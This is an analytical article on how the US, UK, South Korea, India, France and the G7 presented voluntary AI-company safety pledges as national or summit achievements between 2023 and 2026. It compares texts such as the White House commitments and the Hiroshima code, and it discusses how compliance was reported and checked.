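# Governments presenting company AI pledges as national contributions at international summits

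## What it means to present a company's promise as a country's contribution

Since 2023 governments have held international meetings on artificial intelligence, and at several of them the most specific safety promises came from companies, not states. The clearest example is from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, when the co-hosts, the United Kingdom and South Korea, announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). In the document, the companies promised to publish how they would measure and limit severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but neither government made any promises.

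Both governments nonetheless treated the companies' commitments as a result of their summit. The UK government announced in its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that the two countries "have secured commitment from 16 global AI tech companies". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke of "delivering concrete progress". The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, was more careful about authorship, saying that global AI companies had established the commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments.

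The British government and AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classify the same document differently. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appears on the government's website as "Guidance", a label that usually marks official advice. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) classes it as a proposal from "a private-sector company". AGORA's classification is more accurate, because "organisations" is the subject of every undertaking in the text. The opening line names the two governments that announced the commitments, and after that governments appear only as outsiders whom a company may consult or inform.

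A national contribution is whatever a government presents abroad as its own country's part in a shared effort. In climate diplomacy the idea is formal, and the 2015 Paris Agreement requires every party to submit a "nationally determined contribution". AI diplomacy has no equivalent, so the phrase is used here as a description, not a legal category. Presenting a company's pledge this way is not improper in itself, since persuading 16 competitors to agree on one text takes some work. But an audience that hears "the UK and Republic of Korea have secured commitment" may wrongly conclude that the two states have bound themselves to something.

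### Company pledges, political commitments and state obligations

Summit documents use the word "commitment" for at least three different things.

- A company pledge is a public, voluntary promise by an AI developer about how it will build, test or release its systems. Example: at Seoul the companies undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.
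- A political commitment is a promise that a government makes in a declaration or communiqué and that does not bind it legally, whatever other legal relevance the text may have. Example: at the same summit, countries said that they would work together on defining when the risks of a model become severe.
- A state obligation is something that a government must do, under a treaty or under its own law. Example: on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Ecns.cn's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) recorded; an agreement of that type binds its members once it enters into force.

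The two Seoul examples are very similar, since both are called commitments and both concern thresholds. At the end of the summit, the UK government explained in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that the companies' agreements were about "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", whereas countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". Yet a company could release a model above its threshold without any state breaking its word, and companies would still be bound by their pledges if governments failed to agree on any thresholds.

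Reporters have confused company pledges with government commitments in both directions. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* says that the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 "has the companies pledge to develop AI responsibly". In fact, 28 countries and the European Union signed that declaration, and no company did. The Statesman's *New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, saying that pledges announced in New Delhi in February 2026 "have been agreed to by participating nations". According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), these were voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced and AI companies endorsed.

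Some of the people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, said in the British press release that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to the AI company xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. If a legislature writes a pledge into law, the duty usually falls on the companies, and the state enforces it. Without such a law, compliance depends on the companies' goodwill and fear of embarrassment.

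A head of state's presence does not by itself make a company pledge a national contribution. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump hosted AI executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, and that six of them signed an accord on safety standards for increasingly powerful systems. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, lists internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight among the accord's terms, and notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord is a company pledge made at a domestic event, and would become a national contribution if American officials presented it to other governments as their country's share of the work.

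### Four ways to use a pledge

A government can carry the content of a company's pledge into a text that other governments adopt, as the United States did in 2023. On 21 July, seven American companies and the Biden administration announced a set of voluntary promises, the White House commitments. Much of their substance reappeared in the Hiroshima code, the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 published on 30 October. The code has the backing of the G7 governments and is addressed to developers everywhere. It does not name the seven companies, so a reader cannot tell from it which firm had promised what.

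A host can also leave the pledge unchanged and announce who signed, as Britain and South Korea did at Seoul. India did the same in New Delhi. DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented company pledges as the outcome of the summit and said that they position "India at the forefront" of a view of AI governance led by the Global South. The host contributes the invitation and the pressure of a deadline, but may have little hold over the firms afterwards. The Seoul text defines a company's "home government" as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. By that definition, South Korea was the home government of two signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and Britain of none, since the list groups London's Google DeepMind with its American parent. Nine of the 16 signatories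 were American.

China has gathered domestic pledges under national bodies. Its Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, collected safety promises from Chinese developers. A separate network of Chinese institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted at the February 2025 Paris summit. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI or study its risks in other countries. The national label fits more easily here because China is the signatories' home country and its government could turn their promises into rules. It is still hard for foreign counterparts to judge how far an alliance or a network speaks for the state.

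Finally, governments and companies can sign one text together, as they did with the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists heads of state and government and company chiefs under the same declaration. Some of its sentences assign a promise to "policy makers" and others to "developers", which keeps political commitments and company pledges apart. Others just say "we". The sentence "we commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" could be a government's promise to supervise companies or a company's promise to follow the standards, and the wording does not show which. The signatories' classifications do not resolve this either, since the text is a "diplomatic statement" on the Dutch site and a press release in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

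These uses overlap, and later texts cite earlier ones. The British press release from Seoul names the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code as forerunners, and the Paris Call cites the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments. This makes double counting easy. A promise to let outsiders test models appears, in varying words, in the White House commitments, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call. Four sets of governments have been able to present it as an outcome, and some of the companies behind it are the same.

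### The meetings from 2023 to 2026

Most of the material comes from nine meetings or processes. The last two columns of the table show participation and signing separately, because the participants and the signatories differed more than once.

| Date | Meeting | Host | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | G7 Hiroshima process | Japan | Member | Not a member |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Took part and signed | Took part and signed |
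| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | Took part and signed | Did not sign the ministers' statement |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India | Took part, did not sign | Took part and signed |
| July 2025 | World AI Conference (WAIC), Shanghai | China | No prominent government role | Host |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | Took part and signed | Took part and signed |
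| June 2026 | G7 summit, Evian | France | Took part | Not a member |
| July 2026 | WAIC, Shanghai | China | No leader among the named guests | Host |
| November 2026 | Paris Call meeting | France | Took part, did not sign | Did not sign |

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. China was among the 58 countries that did, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations backed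 it, and that it contained no concrete commitments. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that neither his government nor China's signed.

Unlike the other meetings, WAIC is an annual trade and policy conference, held in Shanghai with central government backing. President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference. The Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) lists the UN Secretary-General and leaders from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand among the guests, and reports that more than 100 countries and international organisations attended.

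At some of these meetings, companies have come close to standing in for countries. The British government said the Seoul signatories included "representation from the US and China", but the Chinese representation was one company, Zhipu.ai. China's government did not join the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued at the same summit. At Evian, the G7 leaders ended their talks with a session on AI, according to the Associated Press' *G7 summit focuses on contentious future of AI* (2026). The guest list for the working lunch resembled a set of national delegations, with at least one company from every G7 member. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, followed by those of Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana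 AI and Britain's Synthesia.

### Five questions for each case

Any announcement of this kind raises five questions: who drafted the promise, who signed it, how a government presented it, what that government itself promised, and what anyone checked afterwards.

Authorship matters because companies that help to write a pledge can promise what they already do. There is some reason to suspect that this happened in Seoul. The press release says that companies will publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and in the same release OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to the framework that her company had adopted the year before. The pledge did ask other firms to catch up, but the number of signatures overstates the number of companies that changed what they were doing.

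A list of signatories needs a date because it can change. The British government had added further organisations to the Seoul list by 7 February 2025. The Paris Call's list changed faster. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch version, dated the following day, lists nine of each.

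Governments often present a summit text as stronger than it is. After the Paris meeting, President Emmanuel Macron wrote in French that "we have obtained commitments from all", although the United States had taken part without signing. Governments' own promises also need to be examined separately, because some are worded more firmly than others. In the same text, policy makers "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers but only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

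The Seoul commitments leave most of the checking to the companies themselves. Each company is to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its own safety framework. A company could say that no outsiders take part and still keep that part of its promise. The text does not appoint anyone to review the answers.

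## How the United States took the White House commitments to the G7

The United States was the first government to present company AI pledges abroad as a national contribution. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden hosted seven companies at the White House to announce their pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Within days his cabinet was offering these pledges to the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. The G7's Hiroshima code, issued that October, repeats whole phrases from the American text. Biden's officials later cited the code as an achievement of US diplomacy, although it calls on developers to do nearly all the work.

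### Eight promises, eventually from 16 companies

The White House's announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the commitments both as "secured" by the administration and as something the companies had "chosen to undertake". These descriptions may both be true. The text does not name a drafter, but the two sides had been talking for months. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies then asked for a further meeting on cybersecurity.

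The full text is the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). In it the companies undertook to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system do harm, with the help of outside experts;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy;
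4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. use advanced AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House announced eight more signatories in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

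The promises covered less than the headlines suggested. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the July text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company could therefore keep releasing weaker models without having to report on their safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. That threshold made more sense for firms such as Adobe or Salesforce, which were unlikely to overtake OpenAI.

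The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In the original document, the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

### What Washington told other governments

The July White House announcement listed 20 governments that the administration had "already consulted" about the commitments, including all six of the other G7 countries. The remaining 14 were spread across several regions: the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. The EU's institutions and China were not on the list, as PYMNTS's *What's Missing from America's AI Safety Pledge?* noted at the time.

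The July text also connected the companies to diplomacy. In it, the administration said it wanted the companies' promises to "support and complement" what Japan was doing as leader of the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on generative AI. The same sentence mentioned Britain's coming AI summit and India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

By September the White House was making stronger claims. It said it had consulted the same 20 governments "in developing these commitments", which implies that they helped shape the text, something the July announcement had not clearly claimed. It also said that the commitments "complement" the Hiroshima process, whereas in July it had said only that they sought to do so. Neither announcement describes what any government said when consulted, or whether the text changed as a result.

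Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had been more direct in a 24 July article, *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They wrote that over the coming weeks the United States would work through the G7 "to expand and internationalise these commitments". They thought the G7's work could inform a code of conduct "for private actors and governments". The October code allows public bodies to endorse it as developers of AI, but it contains no rules for governments as regulators, buyers or users of AI.

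After the G7 published the code, American officials described it as fulfilling the plan. On 15 November Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, told senators that it "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments". In written answers printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), he described the code's 11 principles as "directly inspired by" the commitments and called the code "a significant diplomatic achievement that advances the United States' approach to AI governance".

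The following May, the US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) said that the United States had "internationalized and expanded on" the commitments through the G7 and was now recruiting countries and companies beyond it. In *Advancing Sustainable Development Through Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a speech in New York during the UN's high-level week, Blinken (2024) presented the voluntary commitments, which seven companies had made 14 months earlier, as the start of an American contribution to the United Nations. He went from the commitments to the G7 code, then to the summits in Britain and South Korea, and finally to a UN General Assembly resolution that the United States had developed and every member had adopted by consensus.

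### The two texts compared

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has 11 "actions". Each of the eight American commitments has a counterpart among them, and three of the actions are new.

| White House commitment | Code | What matches | What the G7 added | What it dropped or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Action 1 | Outside testers; biological, chemical, cyber and self-replication risks | Nuclear risks, threats to democracy, traceable data | Attention to the listed risks only "as appropriate" |
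| 2. Information sharing | Action 4 | Joining a forum; sharing news of attempts to defeat safeguards | Reporting of incidents, including to public authorities | The US government's risk framework as a model standard |
| 3. Weight security | Action 6 | Limited access, secure storage, detection of insider threats | Servers, datasets, physical security | Little |
| 4. Reports of flaws | Action 2 | Bounties, contests and prizes | Monitoring after release, records of incidents | A commitment became encouragement |
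| 5. Marking AI content | Action 7 | Identifier of the service or model; detection tools | Content beyond sound and images; labels | Only "where technically feasible" |
| 6. Public reporting | Action 3 | Capabilities, limitations, test results | Risks to human rights; keeping reports up to date | Little |
| 7. Research on risks | Action 8 | Bias, privacy, protection of children | Democratic values, disinformation, climate impact | Support for trust and safety teams |
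| 8. Society's challenges | Action 9 | Climate, health, education | The UN's development goals | Cyber threats as an example |
| None | Actions 5, 10, 11 | | Risk management policies; technical standards; data quality, personal data and copyright | |

The two texts share specific wording, which is stronger evidence of a link than shared topics, since most governments had the same worries in 2023. On watermarking, both require "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" and add that user information need not be included. On cyber risks, both include the phrase "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Both propose "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", in that order. Both call for a robust programme to detect insider threats, "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets".

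That last phrase is also a clue that the G7 text borrowed from the White House text. In the White House text, "their" refers to "companies making this commitment", the subject of the paragraph. In the G7 version, the sentence begins "This further includes establishing", and "their" refers to organisations mentioned two sentences earlier, so the pronoun seems to be left over from the White House wording.

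The code contains other traces of a company pledge. It is supposed to be "voluntary guidance", and no company had signed it when it appeared. Yet action 1 refers to "organizations making these commitments", and in several places the organisations "commit" to do things. Someone seems to have taken a pledge, replaced "companies" with "organizations", and changed most but not all of the verbs from "commit" to "should".

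In July the companies committed to establishing bounty schemes for new models, or adding AI to their existing schemes. Under the code, organisations are only "encouraged to consider" such schemes "for example", so a company that considered a bounty and decided against it would have followed the code.

In other respects the G7 asked for more. Its code has developers document incidents and share reports of them, while the White House text does not contain the word "incident". The G7 also dropped the frontier threshold, so the code covers "the most advanced AI systems" without defining them and applies throughout a system's life, not just at a new release. It added a general prohibition, absent from the White House text, that organisations "should not develop or deploy" systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to human rights.

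Action 11 of the G7 code, on data, is one of three actions with no counterpart in the White House commitments. In it, the G7 encourages developers to respect other people's intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content". The White House commitments cover only the AI companies' own intellectual property, in a promise to guard their model weights like trade secrets. Authors and news publishers would have cared about action 11 more than any other, but the G7 worded it gently. Developers are "encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards", and in the firmest sentence the G7 reminds them to comply with the law.

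### Who else shaped the code

The shared wording means that one text drew on the other or that both drew on an earlier source. It does not show who introduced the wording in the negotiations, and other governments had their own plans for a code.

Japan, which held the G7 presidency, had started the process before the White House announced anything. According to *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, digital ministers agreed on 30 April to set up G7 discussions of generative AI, and the leaders' declaration of 20 May told ministers to create the Hiroshima process within the year. The agenda already covered governance, protection of intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The code departs from the White House text on two of these, disinformation and the protection of other people's intellectual property. The Japanese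 agenda seems to have supplied subjects that the American companies had left out.

The EU had wanted a voluntary code for some time. On 31 May, seven weeks before the White House event, Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission said that Europe and the United States were drawing one up. According to the Associated Press' *U.S., Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), her reason was that the binding rules the EU was preparing, the future AI Act, would not take effect for up to three years, and a voluntary code would cover the gap. The idea of a stopgap code therefore came at least as much from Europe as from the United States. The code keeps that purpose, since organisations are to follow it "while governments develop more enduring" rules.

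The European Commission's history of the code, *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), leaves out Washington's pledge. It describes how the EU and the other G7 members jointly developed guiding principles, consulted stakeholders on them and then based the code on them. EU Reporter carried the Commission's notice of that consultation, which covered 11 draft principles that G7 ministers had already agreed. In the same 2023 document, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented the code as Europe's work, saying that the EU was "contributing to AI guardrails and governance at global level" and that the code reflected "EU values". Two weeks later, Fick told the Senate that the same code advanced the American approach.

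Both accounts can be right. The principles are the headings of the code's actions, and the Commission may well have negotiated all of them. But the most distinctive borrowings are in the paragraphs under the headings, which were written to turn the principles into guidance. By then the White House text had been public for weeks, and it contained paragraphs that could be used under eight of the 11 headings.

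The G7 names one more source in the code, the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, place those principles in a wave of texts about values such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and note that such values proved hard to turn into standards that anyone could apply. They also argue that the code "aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members". That explains why seven governments and the EU could accept the code within months, but not why it has a clause about contests and prizes for finding flaws.

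Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), citing unnamed government sources, reported that the G7 reached agreement while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy with the Americans. This is consistent with a leading American role in the negotiations, but a minister's travel schedule is weak evidence of who drafted the code.

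It is well documented that American officials said in July they would take the commitments to the G7, that the code adopted in October shares distinctive wording with them, and that those officials later said the commitments had inspired the code. American negotiators probably supplied the shared passages, though this is an inference. The main alternative is that both texts drew on an earlier EU–US draft, in which case some of the "American" wording would be partly European. It is less certain that the seven companies shaped the code. They had agreed to the clauses before the G7 adopted them, and Fick told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the private sector had been involved in every G7 consultation. But he did not say that companies had asked for particular words, and the additions on copyright and democracy suggest that they did not get everything they wanted.

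### What the G7 governments promised

In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October, the leaders "welcome" the code and call on developers to commit to applying it. They give their own ministers administrative tasks, which are to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year, consult governments, companies and civil society inside and outside the G7, and write a work plan. They also say the documents "will be reviewed and updated as necessary".

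The code contains a slightly firmer promise, in which the G7 governments "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable. This is a political commitment in the sense used here, but a modest one, because governments could keep it by putting forward proposals that nobody adopted. The code also includes a reminder that states must respect international human rights law, which already bound them. The governments do not undertake to pass a law, test a model or favour suppliers who follow the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa record that ministers endorsed the wider framework on 1 December, so the governments at least met their deadline.

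A non-binding code can still affect companies. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an earlier version of the same two scholars' analysis, suggests that firms might cite such a code in private contracts and that courts might consider it when deciding whether a developer had been negligent. Both routes would again put the burden on developers, without giving anyone a claim against a G7 government.

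### Who reports, and what the OECD checks

The G7 governments acted on the promise about monitoring in a later work plan, where they undertook to introduce "appropriate tools and mechanisms" for tracking how companies apply the code. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, they gave the job to the OECD. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force that informed the design. Most were companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*.

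The reporting framework, a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions, opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD publishes the answers in full. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* named ten large firms that had promised to take part in the first cycle, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and Softbank from Japan.

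The OECD verifies little of what organisations report. Under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations that commit to the code and file a report can appear with their logos under a Hiroshima brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that has acted inconsistently with its own report. Because staff do not check the substance, they would presumably learn of such a case from a journalist, a whistleblower or a rival.

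Participation grew slowly after the first round and stayed low for a code that the G7 addressed to advanced AI developers worldwide. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed submissions from 20 organisations for the OECD in 2025. By December of that year 24 organisations in eight countries had published reports, and by 4 May 2026 the number was 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group.

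The December figure comes from the University of Tokyo's *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026), an account of an event that Japan's Cabinet Office and communications ministry supported. More of the reports came from Japan than from any other country, and the organisers wrote that it was no exaggeration to say Japan was leading international disclosure on AI governance. They were presenting company reports as national leadership, just as company promises had been presented in Washington two years earlier. The number of reports also does not measure how much risk the reporting firms create, since a Japanese telecoms company and OpenAI each count as one.

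The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside a G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris (OECD, 2026). The new version is meant for small firms and for businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that have promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris metro operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Meta, which both served on the original task force, are not on the list, though Anthropic filed in the first round and both companies can report without pledging.

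Many of the new names are French, as expected, since France chairs the G7 and the launch was in Paris. A pattern seems to be forming between Tokyo and Paris, with companies taking part when their own government promotes the framework. If so, the framework would be a fair measure of how well governments recruit domestic companies but a poor measure of how safely the most capable models are built. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for including reports in its next analysis.

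### How the companies scored on the original promises

No government set up even this much for the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, tried to make up for this by scoring all 16 signatories.

The researchers first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases taken verbatim from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then collected what each company had published itself up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 scores each. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

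The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both had 67%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but 17% fits the individual scores.) The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies met that commitment automatically because they did not make audio or image models.

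Companies did worst on some of the clauses that the G7 had copied most closely. The Hiroshima code repeats the sentence about insider threats almost word for word, and only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-threat programme. Both texts also refer to helping people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of the technology, and none of the 16 companies met that indicator. G7 governments had thus asked developers everywhere to follow practices for which, more than a year later, the original signatories could show little or no public evidence.

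A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because only the commitment on public reporting called for published evidence. Firms also have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and some signatories hardly built models, so the commitment to protect weights had little relevance to them. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Wang and colleagues measured what companies were willing to disclose, and an outsider would need that evidence before believing any government that cited the pledges.

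The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September. Two months is too short to explain the gap, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, high scores partly reflect what companies were already doing when they signed. The researchers recommend that future signatories report within six months on what they did for each promise, so that readers can see what the companies did because of the pledges.

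### After January 2025

Fick had described Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as "the natural next step" after the voluntary commitments. President Donald Trump rescinded the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone". The companies had made those pledges themselves, so a new president could not cancel them as he could an executive order.

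The survival of the commitments placed very little burden on the companies. The Biden administration had created no office to monitor the commitments and no reporting schedule, and the White House page that announced the second group of signatories is now in an archive marked "frozen in time". Under their own terms, the commitments continue until regulation replaces them. But a company that stopped keeping one would not have to notify anybody, and the administration that undertook to "remind these companies of their responsibilities" is no longer in office.

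The new administration was less enthusiastic about international texts and declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. It still used voluntary promises, including an accord that six AI executives signed at Trump's White House in September 2026. The G7 code continued without its most active sponsor. The OECD opened the first reporting round 18 days after Trump's inauguration, and three of the seven companies that appeared with Biden in July 2023 (Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI) have since pledged to report under the 2026 version.

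## How Britain and South Korea showcased company signatories at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 published the Hiroshima code. American officials had put their companies' promises into a text for other governments to endorse, while British ministers invited the companies to the summit and announced what they had agreed to there. The companies at Bletchley agreed to pre-release testing, on terms so loose that people still disagree about whether anyone broke them. In Seoul six months later, companies agreed to a written text with a deadline, so outsiders could count how many met it.

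### Company safety policies, published on request

In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. That day the government also published its own paper suggesting practices in nine areas. It said these were a point of reference, not mandatory policy.

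One of the nine areas was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, which introduced it earlier in 2023. The first company policy of this kind, Anthropic's, followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

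Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the government's paper. Fifteen researchers took part, giving two points where a policy met a practice, one where it might and none where it did not. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. This was a quick review of documents, and misunderstandings affected some of the points. Anthropic, for example, seems to have read a question about training data as one about its users' data.

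Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished one. This result was the most relevant to the Seoul summit seven months later, where 16 companies promised to publish very similar policies.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let British officials test models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that the companies had committed to "early or priority access". The two sides had negotiated that phrase but not the technical details. Officials then asked for the model weights, and the companies refused, partly because other governments would want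 the same. The officials settled for testing models on the companies' own computers, on condition that the companies kept no logs of the tests.

On 2 November, leaders from ten countries and the EU discussed testing with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before but did not take part in this session. Britain, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023).

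In the statement, developers acknowledge a "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing", which they were already doing, but no company promises to hand over a model before release. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own testing and to share results. All the participants express an ambition to work together to put the session's outcomes into practice.

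British ministers described the outcome more strongly elsewhere. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the participants had agreed to "state-led testing" of upcoming models before their release. Later in the summary, the companies agree only to "support" their next models undergoing "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". Sunak called the outcome "a historic agreement" in the press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. A chair's summary is the host's account, and no company signed this one. The companies may well have promised more aloud than the statement records, but only the people in the room would know what they promised.

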